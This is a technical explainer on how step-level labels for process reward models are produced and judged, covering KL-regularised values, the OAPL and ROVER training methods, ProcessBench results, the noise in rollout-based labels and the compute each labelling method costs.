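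The right label for a step depends on how the solution will continue. Suppose that after step D, the base model is equally likely to write a line from which it succeeds 50% of the time or a line from which it always fails. After step E, it succeeds 30% of the time whichever line comes next. If the base model continues on its own, E is better, with a success rate of 30% against 25%, and a mean over rollouts ranks the two steps correctly. If a search can recognise and choose the better next line, D is better, with a success rate of 50% against 30%, and a maximum over accurately scored next steps ranks them correctly.

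### A value between the mean and the maximum

The KL-regularised value is a compromise between the typical continuation and the best one. It is the highest score that a new policy $\pi'$ can achieve when it earns the usual reward $r$ but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two policies are. It is the average of $\ln(\pi'/\pi)$ over the text that the new policy writes. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty and has nothing to do with the learning rate in the previous section. After step $a$ from prefix $s$, the highest achievable score is

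$$Q_\beta(s,a) = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\exp(r/\beta) \mid s,a\right]$$

The expectation is over rollouts from the base model. If a share $q$ of them succeed and the reward is 0 or 1, this becomes $\beta \ln(1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta})$. The value runs from the mean to the maximum as β falls:

| β | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
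| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

These numbers are success rates minus a penalty. At β = 1, the best policy after A would succeed 54% of the time and incur a penalty of 0.12, for a value of 0.42.

It may seem odd that rollouts from the base model are enough to value a different, better policy. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, show why this works for text. The Bellman equation for the regularised problem is

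$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\exp\big(Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing by β and taking exponentials turns the right-hand side into an ordinary average. Text has no random transitions, so the same average applies at the longer prefix and at every later point until the solution ends. For a prefix with value *V*, exp(*V*/β) is therefore the base model's average of exp(*r*/β) over complete solutions from that prefix. In the running example at β = 1, exp(*V*/β) is 1.515 after A and 1.172 after B. If the base model picks A and B equally often, the average is 1.344, so the prefix before them has a value of log 1.344, or about 0.30. Putting that prefix's success rate of 0.20 into the formula gives the same result.

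The calculation doesn't require bootstrapping or a maximum over a value model's scores. It requires deterministic transitions, because randomness in the environment would put another average between the logarithm and the exponential. When the reward is 0 or 1, a developer can train one model to predict the base model's success rate, then convert its predictions for any β.

Converting after training also avoids a bias. If a developer converts the results of a few rollouts directly into a label, the logarithm makes the label too low on average. With eight rollouts and β = 0.2, the expected labels are 0.71 for A and 0.37 for B, instead of 0.76 and 0.55. With one rollout, the formula returns the reward itself, so the expected label is the mean reward, whatever the value of β.

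For a 0/1 reward, the KL-regularised value always rises with the base model's success rate, so the two rank steps in the same order. E stays above D at every β, even though a search that picks the better next line would do better after D. That search chooses one line and leaves the rest to the base model. The KL-regularised value is instead calculated for a new policy that can adjust every later choice, including the last one, with a single KL penalty for all of those changes together.

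### Using the value to choose steps

The ranking stays the same, but the regularised values determine how often a policy should choose each step. The best policy for a given β picks a step with probability proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\exp(Q_\beta(s,a)/\beta)$. If the base model is equally likely to write A or B, this policy chooses A 56% of the time at β = 1 and 74% at β = 0.2. As β approaches 0, the figure approaches 75%, the share of the base model's correct solutions that pass through A.

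If the same formula uses the base model's ordinary Q-values, the policy instead converges to always choosing A and then a correct last step as β approaches 0. Both policies succeed every time in this limit, but the one with ordinary Q-values moves further from the base model, with a KL divergence of 1.90 instead of 1.61, and never produces the correct solutions that go through B.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where their method was more accurate and stayed closer to the base model than earlier methods that used ordinary Q-values. When the task was to find a path through a star-shaped graph, however, a method with ordinary Q-values did about as well as theirs. Both methods corrected the base model's tendency to choose the first branch at random. Regularised values may therefore help mainly by keeping the model close to the base model, and may improve accuracy only on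 some tasks.

Small errors in the values can undermine this benefit over long texts. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a base model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and a text succeeds if it contains no *c*. With exact values, a guided policy writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the value model overrates every text that ends in *a* by 10%, the policy writes *a* about 52% of the time. Over 400 letters, this raises the expected number of *a*'s from 200 to about 210, a shift of about one standard deviation. Every text still succeeds, so the error reduces the variety of the texts but not their accuracy.

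A trained policy also contains information about advantages. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives, for language-model agents, that if a policy is optimal for the regularised objective, a step's advantage equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under that policy and under the base model. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy writes A with probability 0.742 and the base model with probability 0.50. The formula gives 0.2 × ln(0.742/0.50) ≈ 0.08, which matches the regularised value of A (0.76) minus that of the prefix (0.68). A developer with both models could compute these estimates without rollouts, but they are exact only if training reached the optimum.

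### The regularised value as a step label

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, used the KL-regularised value to label individual steps. They sampled 15 solutions to each problem from GSM8K and MATH, and 16 completions from each step. They then trained reward models on soft, hard and regularised labels from these completions. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems when each reward model chose among 64 solutions per problem.

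| Model that wrote the solutions | Size of reward model | Soft labels | Regularised labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 1 billion | 35.5 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | 3 billion | 40.2 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 8 billion | 68.3 | 70.4 | 68.8 |

The standard deviations across five repeats were between 0.4 and 1.3 points, so the advantage is small, but it appears in all three comparisons. Hanning Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, and the expected value of each of the three labels rises with the completer's success rate. Reward models that predicted these expected values perfectly would therefore choose the same solutions whichever label they were trained on. The advantage must come from how well the networks learn the labels, for example because the regularised labels space the most important success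 rates further apart.

The best β also differed between datasets. On MATH, it was 0.5 to 1, which gives a step with one success in 16 a label of 0.17 or less. On the easier GSM8K, it was about 0.07, which raises that label to 0.82, much closer to a hard label. The comparison used the same test sets as the main results, so some of the reported gain may come from choosing a β that happened to suit those problems.

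### Training on old samples with OAPL

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses two copies of the model. One writes answers and the other learns from them. The copy that writes may be several updates behind, and many training methods try to correct for the difference by reweighting its answers. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, introduced a method called OAPL that uses the KL-regularised value to learn from old answers without reweighting. It works as follows:

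1. The writing copy, π, produces a group of answers to each question, and a program checks them.
2. The program estimates the value of the question from the rewards in the group, $\hat{V} = \beta \ln \big(\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_i \exp(r_i/\beta)\big)$, where *G* is the number of answers.
3. The learning copy, π′, trains on each answer *y* by minimising $\big(\beta \ln \tfrac{\pi'(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - (r - \hat{V})\big)^2$, where *x* is the question.
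4. After a fixed number of updates, the program copies the new weights to the writing copy and discards the old answers.

The loss uses the relation between advantages and probabilities from the previous part. If the value is exact rather than estimated, the optimal policy makes every squared difference zero, whichever policy generated the answers. OAPL needs only the value of the question alone, so it doesn't label steps or train a value model. It adapts the loss from *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), which trains on fresh answers from the current model.

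Ritter and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters for competition mathematics, comparing OAPL with GRPO, a common method that reinforces answers with above-average rewards in their group. They updated OAPL's writing copy only every 50 iterations, while GRPO's was at most one iteration behind. OAPL was more accurate on all three sets of competition problems and kept the model's outputs more varied. It also remained stable when they doubled the interval to 100 iterations.

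For programming, Ritter and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with OAPL in two rounds, with about 400 updates between copies in the first. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, it matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 sampled answers and DeepCoder about 650,000, or about 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early answers count as half. The saving in samples is better supported than any advantage in accuracy, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints tested on these problems and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%. In *KARL* (2026), a project that trained knowledge agents with OAPL, a single round on a fixed set of answers produced a noticeably better model.

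In the successful version of OAPL, Ritter and colleagues departed from the theory by using β = 1 to estimate the value but β = 0.001 in the regression. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. With β = 0.001 throughout, the estimated value would be 0.999, almost the maximum, and the regression target would make each correct answer four times as likely, raising their combined probability from 0.25 to 1. With β = 1 for the value, the estimate is 0.36, much closer to the mean of 0.25, and the target multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{643}$. No policy could do this for all correct answers, because their total probability would far exceed 1. The targets still indicate which answers the model should favour, but the proof that the optimal policy minimises the loss no longer applies.

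*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues, 2026) explains why the mismatch helps. It proves that with one β throughout and a small group of answers, the regression favours high-reward answers even more strongly than the intended policy would. A larger β for the value brings the estimate closer to the mean and makes the updates more cautious. The paper also proposes a simpler alternative that subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and then adds β.

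They tested this on Qwen3-8B with four answers per question. Their version stayed stable for β between 0.001 and 0.1, and when the copy of the model that wrote the answers was up to 256 updates behind. OAPL became unstable when β was small or that copy was far behind. The test supports their explanation, but it used OAPL with a single β, so it doesn't show that the version Ritter and colleagues used would also become unstable.

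Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, also start from the regularised value and end up close to the mean. They steer agents whose weights they can't access by running several attempts in parallel, dropping weak ones and copying promising ones. Their theory requires the regularised value, but they train the value model on the outcome of one attempt from each state, so it learns the mean. They found that this worked well compared with the regularised target, which takes more computation.

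### The values of a random policy

Even the typical outcome of a very poor policy can identify the best step. This follows from the theorem by He and colleagues in the first section, which says that always taking the token with the highest Q-value under a uniformly random policy is optimal. The theorem assumes a tree of possible texts, deterministic transitions, a length limit and a final reward of 0 or 1. Its proof starts from the fact that a token's Q-value is positive exactly when a correct ending can follow, and then works through the text one token at a time:

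1. If the question has a correct solution, at least one first token has a positive Q-value, so the token with the highest Q-value does too.
2. A correct ending can still follow the new prefix, so the same argument applies to the next token.
3. The text eventually ends. The Q-value of the last token equals its reward, so a positive value means that the answer is correct.

Without a 0/1 reward, the random policy's values can favour the wrong step. If one step always earns 0.6 and another earns 1 in a tenth of its endings and 0 in the rest, their values under the random policy are 0.6 and 0.1. These values favour the first step, but the second is optimal because it can lead to a reward of 1.

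Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) had already tested how often the idea works in practice in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They calculated exact values for 155 deterministic environments, mainly video games and small grid worlds. Always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy was optimal in 104 of them. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments but in only 15 of the other 51. The theorem doesn't guarantee that following the random policy's values is optimal in games like these, because they can have rewards along the way and several routes to the same state.

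For language models, the theorem's guarantee is weaker than it seems, because "optimal" here means reaching a correct answer, and a correct answer can follow almost any prefix. A policy that writes a page of nonsense and then states the right answer is optimal in this sense. The random policy's exact values would be highest for stating the answer immediately, because random text is more likely to finish a short answer that has already begun than to produce a long derivation and then the answer. Calculating these values would require knowing the answer in advance, so they can't replace reasoning.

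Sampling can't supply them either. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random policy writes a particular sequence of ten tokens less than once in 10⁵¹ attempts. In any practical number of attempts, all would fail, so every estimated value would be 0. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar limit for the general problem: if only one sequence of actions earns a reward, any algorithm may have to try about half of all sequences to have an even chance of finding it. The base model's values are much easier to estimate because the base model already writes plausible solutions.

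### From the theorem to a training method

He and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method called ROVER, but the method doesn't evaluate a random policy. It samples answers from the current model. It represents a token's Q-value by the logarithm of how much training has changed the token's probability since the last round of sampling, multiplied by a temperature ρ. The training target for a token is

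$$\tilde{r} + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{V}} Q(s', a')$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the answer's reward minus the average reward in its group, $s'$ is the text after the token, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. The average over the vocabulary comes from the Bellman equation for a random policy. But the theorem has one reward at the end, while ROVER adds the adjusted reward at every token.

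A toy task in the paper shows how much difference this makes. A policy writes three letters, each chosen from A, B, C and D, and four of the 64 possible sequences are correct. To find several solutions, ROVER replaces the greedy choice with a softmax, which chooses each letter with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/ρ). He and colleagues report that ROVER with ρ = 1 found all four sequences and succeeded every time. The same softmax over the random policy's exact values would succeed only about 14% of the time, so ROVER must have learned different values. The gap would be much larger for text, because if one token had a value of 1 and 100,000 others had a value of 0, the softmax would choose the good token only 0.003% of the time.

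ROVER nevertheless did well in experiments. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems and compared ROVER with several existing methods, including GRPO and its refinement DAPO. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer across six mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | ROVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.3 | 35.3 | 34.8 | 36.5 |
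| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |

ROVER outperformed the best existing method by 7.3 points with the larger model but only 1.2 with the smaller one. Its answers were also more varied. On three difficult competitions, the share of problems that the larger model solved at least once in 256 attempts was 16.8 points higher with ROVER than with the best alternative. The experiments covered models with up to 8 billion parameters and training on mathematical tasks only.

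He and colleagues also varied the weight on the average over the vocabulary. Removing the average made the model's outputs shorter and much less varied, and the model solved fewer problems over repeated attempts. Weights between 0.2 and 1 worked about equally well, while a weight of 5 overwhelmed the reward. The average therefore matters, but possibly for a reason unrelated to the theorem. When training concentrates probability on a few tokens, the logarithms of the other tokens' probabilities fall, and so does their average. This lowers the target for the token that led there and makes the model less likely to settle on one way of continuing.

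## Does a high value mean that a step is correct?

The labels described so far all depend on how a solution might end. A person marking the same solution usually checks whether each step is sound, meaning that it contains no mistake and follows from what came before. A step's value can be low even when the step is sound, or high even when it is wrong.

Researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that predict a step's soundness and for models that predict its value. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes this in a footnote and reserves the term for models that predict soundness. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a step's score as the chance that the text so far leads to a correct final answer.

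A value depends on which model finishes the solution, but soundness doesn't. Soundness also can't recover once it is lost. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* writes $y = 1$ for a prefix that contains an error and $y = 0$ for one that doesn't, so

$$y(s_{t+1}) \ge y(s_t)$$

Adding text to a partial solution can introduce an error but can't remove an earlier one. The solution's value, however, can fall after a mistake and rise again when the model corrects it.

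This rule doesn't suit solutions in which the model goes back and corrects itself. For those, *Beyond the First Error* labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors.

### Wrong steps with high values and sound steps with low ones

A model might simplify 16/64 by cancelling the two sixes and writing 1/4. Cancelling digits isn't valid, but the answer happens to be right. Nearly every rollout from this step will succeed, so the hard label will be 1 and the soft label will be close to 1.

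A wrong step can also get a high label because the completer corrects the error later. Xie and colleagues discuss the problem of finding the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. Since 481 is 13 × 37, the correct answer is 40. If two of eight rollouts correct the error and reach 40, the wrong step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. A reward model trained on hard labels scored the step at 88.9 out of 100.

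A correct step can also have a low value if the problem is too hard for the completer. Suppose that a solution to an olympiad problem opens with a correct step, from which the completer succeeds 2% of the time. There is an 85% chance that eight rollouts will all fail, in which case the step gets the same label as a hopeless one. More rollouts would bring the soft label closer to the step's true value of 0.02, but that value doesn't show whether the step is correct.

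A low score from a trained model may be a bad prediction of the step's value. In another of Xie and colleagues' examples, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, and the reward model's score drops from 90.8 to 40.3. They attribute the drop to the completer's failures, but the completer should seldom get the remaining subtraction and conversion wrong, so the step's true value is probably high.

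### ProcessBench

Researchers need human judgements to test whether a step is sound. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains such judgements for 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The test covers only the first wrong step in each solution, because it is often debatable whether later steps are sound. For example, if a solution finds *x* = 2 instead of 3, the next line may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

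The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. Three of them checked each solution, and up to two more joined if those three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out many disputed cases, and a label of 0 or 1 makes soundness look more clear-cut than it is.

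The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $a_e$ on solutions with an error and $a_c$ on sound ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

A model that accepts every solution has $a_c = 1$ and $a_e = 0$, so its F1 is 0. A model that finds 20% of the errors and accepts 90% of the sound solutions has an F1 of 0.33. The main reported score is usually the average F1 over the four sets of problems, on a scale of 0 to 100.

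The annotations also revealed how often a right answer follows from flawed work:

| Problems | Solutions with a right answer that contain a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The annotators counted a missing justification as an error, so some of these flaws may never have been likely to make the answer wrong. Even so, a successful rollout is weak evidence that the steps before it are sound, and this evidence gets weaker as problems get harder.

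### Three sources of labels

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team compared reward models trained on three kinds of labels. The first kind came from rollouts that Qwen2.5-Math models produced from the steps of 860,000 solutions. The second came from a general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step of the same solutions. The third came from the human-labelled PRM800K dataset. They also trained a model on the public Math-Shepherd labels.

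All four reward models had 7 billion parameters. The table gives each model's accuracy in choosing among eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems, and its F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Best of 8, accuracy | ProcessBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
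| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data, although PRM800K covers only MATH problems. The comparison between the Qwen rollouts and the judge is the cleanest because both used the same solutions.

On OlympiadBench, the model trained on Qwen rollouts found the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones, compared with 35.7% and 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. On GSM8K, however, the model trained on Qwen rollouts had the highest F1 of all, 74.0 against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. A strong completer almost always solves a grade-school problem from a sound step, so repeated failure from a step is good evidence of a mistake.

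Better training on the same labels wouldn't remove the problem. Even a model that perfectly predicts the average hard label from eight rollouts will score a step below 0.5 whenever the completer succeeds from that step less than 8.3% of the time. A developer who treats scores below 0.5 as errors will therefore misclassify sound steps in very hard problems.

Zhang and colleagues responded with the consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the judge and the rollouts place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A model trained on them did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The gain comes from combining sources that tend to make different mistakes, as with the filter that requires a weak and a strong completer to agree.

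With the filter applied to a larger dataset, the 7-billion-parameter reward model reached an F1 of 73.5. The judge scored 61.2 when prompted to find errors itself, so the reward model did more than reproduce the judge's performance. Accuracy in choosing among eight solutions rose to 67.6%, making this the first of these models to beat a majority vote (66.2%).

### Why choosing among solutions hid the difference

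The Qwen rollouts came second to last on ProcessBench but first in choosing among solutions, while human labels did much better on ProcessBench than in choosing. The gaps in choosing are small, but a better judge of steps may gain nothing there because the test counts only final answers.

Suppose a program must choose between two solutions for simplifying 16/64. One gets the correct answer, 1/4, by cancelling the sixes, which is an invalid step. The other correctly reduces the fraction to 4/16 but then writes 1/3. A perfect judge of soundness rejects both, so the program can only guess. A perfect value model scores the last line of the first solution 1 and the last line of the second 0, so the program picks the correct answer. The judge would do as well as the value model if the program could also choose a fully sound solution.

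Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The model trained on Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels and 53.9% for the one trained on the larger filtered dataset. Missing these errors doesn't hurt a reward model's results when only the final answer counts, and may even improve them.

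When solutions are ranked by the minimum or product of their step scores, the lowest-scoring step has the most influence. For four published reward models, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these models' scores partly reflected outcomes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy because the two measure different properties.

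### How label noise depends on the completer

If labels are meant to show whether a step is sound, every rollout label that disagrees with the human one is noise. In September 2025, Ding and colleagues found that 56.2% of labels on ProcessBench were noisy with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer, and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Agreement was much lower than the 86% reported for Math-Shepherd on GSM8K, but the ProcessBench problems are harder, and a label there has to identify the exact position of the first error.

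Their method, SCAN, looks for problems whose difficulty suits the completer. It measures the match by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, which Ding and colleagues call self-confidence:

1. A model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem, and the share with the right answer is its self-confidence.
2. On problems with high self-confidence, solutions with the right answer become examples of sound work without further rollouts.
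3. For solutions with a wrong answer to those problems, the same model completes each step eight times, stopping at the first step from which every rollout fails.
4. The two steps before that point get soft labels, divided by the self-confidence and capped at 1. Earlier steps get hard labels.

The soft labels compensate for the completer's tendency to place an error slightly too late. Without them, the steps just after the true error would get a label of 1 if even one rollout from them reached the right answer. SCAN reduced the noise to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen. It also saves computation, because it needs no rollouts from the steps of solutions with right answers.

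Ding and colleagues used a completer with only 1.5 billion parameters to label 101,000 solutions to MATH problems. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labeled solutions reached an F1 of 56.8, about the same as with PRM800K's human labels. Adding 97,000 solutions from two other completers raised it to 59.1. The paper reports a gain of 39.2 points, but its baseline of 19.9 is the untrained model's score when prompted to act as a judge. A fairer test compared two reward models, each trained on 100,000 solutions whose rollout labels had also passed through a filter based on a stronger model, QwQ-32B. F1 was 52.5 without SCAN and 60.8 with it.

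The model that scored 59.1 overall is still weak on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 47.8% of sound solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels. Its overall advantage came from GSM8K and MATH. Choosing problems that the completer can solve makes the labels less noisy, but it also leaves few examples of sound steps in problems that the completer can't solve.

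SCAN also assumes that every step is correct in a solution with the right answer. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that rollouts can't detect when a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. On 60 ProcessBench solutions, their reward model caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

### Noise-aware training

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues tried to correct the labels instead of selecting problems. They started with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, with eight rollouts per step from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. First they applied the check described earlier, in which a language model rejects successful rollouts that explicitly correct the step being labelled. Then they trained a reward model on the labels, and wherever its score differed from a label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with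 the score. They repeated the revision and training three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

The first two columns of results are averages over the four parts of ProcessBench. The last column shows accuracy in choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Labels | Errors found | Sound solutions accepted | F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts only | 20% | 71% | 30.4 | 71.5 |
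| With the self-correction check | 35% | 72% | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| With the check and revised labels | 47% | 74% | 57.4 | 75.9 |

F1 rises by 27 points in total. The published accuracies imply an F1 of about 47 for the middle row, so the check may account for slightly more of that gain than the table shows.

Almost all the improvement from the revision came from finding more errors. Xie and colleagues intended it mainly to correct the low labels that sound steps received because the completer failed later, but the share of sound solutions accepted hardly changed. On OlympiadBench, it stayed between 60% and 61%.

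The self-correction check affected the trained model more than it affected the labels. In a separate test against PRM800K, it raised the accuracy of this completer's labels only from 66.5% to 69.3%. The effect on the model may have been large because the check targets one systematic mistake, high labels for wrong steps. The revision stage is riskier in principle because a model that trains on its own scores can reinforce its own errors, as in fitted Q-iteration. The revision stage depends on the model learning the correct labels before it learns the pattern in the wrong ones.

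In this study, unlike the Qwen study, models that detected errors better also chose better among solutions. Xie and colleagues averaged the step scores of each solution, which suits scores that judge whether a step is sound better than scores that estimate its value. Even so, the final model barely beat a majority vote, at 75.8%. The model trained on unfiltered rollouts did worse than a single answer generated without random sampling, at 72.7%.

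Another approach is to label steps without using the final answer. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a language model checks every step several times and the majority verdict becomes the label. A 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 66.4 when the checking model saw a reference answer. Seeing the answer made the checking model more likely to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to reject sound steps in solutions that ended incorrectly. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority verdict matched their label 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

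### When disagreement is not an error

Using the word "noise" means assuming that the label should measure soundness. Suppose that steps A and B in the running example are both sound. A perfect judge of soundness gives each a score of 1, but the base model succeeds three times as often after A. A program searching for a correct answer needs that information, and the rollout labels of 0.30 and 0.10 are accurate even though both steps are correct.

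Setlur and colleagues argue that rewards for search and training should measure progress towards a correct answer, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find one. For example, a model looking for the cube root of 2,197 might guess 12, get 1,728, and then try 13, which is right. The first guess is wrong, but it shows that the answer is slightly higher. Conversely, a step can be correct without bringing the answer any closer, such as restating the question.

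Zhang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They tried using their reward models to choose each next step, and observed that the soundest step may not lead to the right answer. They describe value models as "particularly well-suited for integration with search strategies" because those models predict what comes later. Estimating a value also doesn't require a complete claim. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to predict the value at every token, without dividing the text into steps.

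If the chance of success is the target, the main noise left in the labels is sampling error, and human judgements aren't needed to measure it. Li and colleagues train a model to predict both the success rate μ and a concentration κ, which indicates how certain the estimate is. Together these define a beta distribution, a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

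$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A predicted success rate of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.29 when κ is 2 and 0.05 when κ is 100. Training maximises the probability of the observed number of successes out of 16 rollouts, which allows for sampling error in the observed share. An additional penalty discourages high certainty when the prediction differs from that share.

On visual mathematics problems, this improved the choice among 16 solutions by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the model used, and kept the ability to detect errors. The method also penalised solutions with many uncertain steps, while the baseline used only average scores, so the gain can't be attributed to the new training objective alone.

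Sound reasoning may still matter in training, even when the goal is a correct answer. *PRIME* (2026) compared rewarding every correct final answer with rewarding it only if a language model also approved the reasoning. The stricter reward raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. Rewarding correct answers reached through faulty reasoning can teach a model habits that fail on other problems. The experiment is evidence against relying on outcomes alone, but it didn't test values for individual steps, so it isn't evidence against rewarding progress.

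The intended use determines which meaning a developer needs:

| Use | What the score should measure |
|---|---|
| Showing a reader the first mistake | Soundness |
| Checking a proof, where the argument is the result | Soundness of every step |
| Choosing the next step in a search | Chance of success, given how the search will continue |
| Choosing a finished solution for its answer | Chance that the answer is right |
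| Deciding which prefix deserves more samples | Chance of success and its uncertainty |
| Rewarding steps in training | Change in the chance of success, plus soundness if flawed reasoning is unacceptable |

A developer who needs to know both whether a step is correct and how valuable it is can predict the two separately. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), a model first checks a step for mathematical errors and inconsistencies, then uses the results to estimate how much the step helps to reach the solution.

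## What does each method cost?

Most of the compute needed to produce a label goes to generating text with a language model. Starting from the same set of solutions, we can compare the three methods by counting how many more steps each has to generate.

### One account for three methods

Wang and colleagues used 8,000 training questions from MATH, with an average of 11 steps per solution. If the base model writes one solution to each question, and each has exactly 11 steps, there are 88,000 steps to label. The last step of each solution gets the solution's reward as its label, so only the other ten steps need more generated text.

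A completion from step *t* is 11 − *t* steps long. One completion from each of the first ten steps therefore takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 steps, and eight from each take 440. Fitted Q-iteration needs six candidate next steps at each of the same ten points, or 60 steps.

| Method | New steps per solution | New steps in total | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts per step | 440 | 3,520,000 | Checking 640,000 answers |
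| Fitted Q-iteration with six candidates | 60 | 480,000 | 480,000 scores and one training run per round |
| One stronger-model completion per step | 55 | 440,000, at a higher price | Checking 80,000 answers |

Eight rollouts per step generate 40 times as much text as the original solutions contain. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Math-Shepherd needs 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model that scores only whole solutions.

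One completion by a stronger model costs the same as eight base-model rollouts when the stronger model's price per step is eight times the base model's. At six times the price, the completion costs a quarter less than the rollouts, and at 20 times, it costs two and a half times as much. But labels that cost the same aren't equally useful. Telling A from B takes about 30 base-model rollouts per step but only two completions by strong model Y, so Y is cheaper up to 15 times the base model's price. Strong model X needs 1,130 completions, so its price would have to be nearly 40 times lower than the base model's to break even.

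Fitted Q-iteration generates slightly more steps than the stronger model does, but at the base model's price. Because the base model never changes, a developer can generate the candidates once and reuse them in every round, but the value model has to score them all again each time. An 11-step solution may need 11 rounds, which take 5.28 million scores and 11 training runs, while the other two methods need one training run each. Scoring a step takes much less compute than writing one, because a network can read all the tokens of a step at once but has to write them one after another.

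### What the account leaves out

Because real solutions vary in length, completions take more compute than they would if every solution had the average length. If half the solutions had 5 steps and half had 17, the average would still be 11, but one completion per step would take an average of 73 new steps per solution instead of 55. The compute for fitted Q-iteration wouldn't change, since it grows in proportion to length. The calculation also assumes that every completion is as long as the rest of the original solution, but a stronger model may write much more, particularly if it checks its own work.

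The time each method takes depends on how much of its work can run in parallel, as well as on how much text it generates. All 640,000 rollouts are independent, so they can run at once with enough hardware. The rounds of fitted Q-iteration have to run in sequence, because each one needs the value model from the round before.

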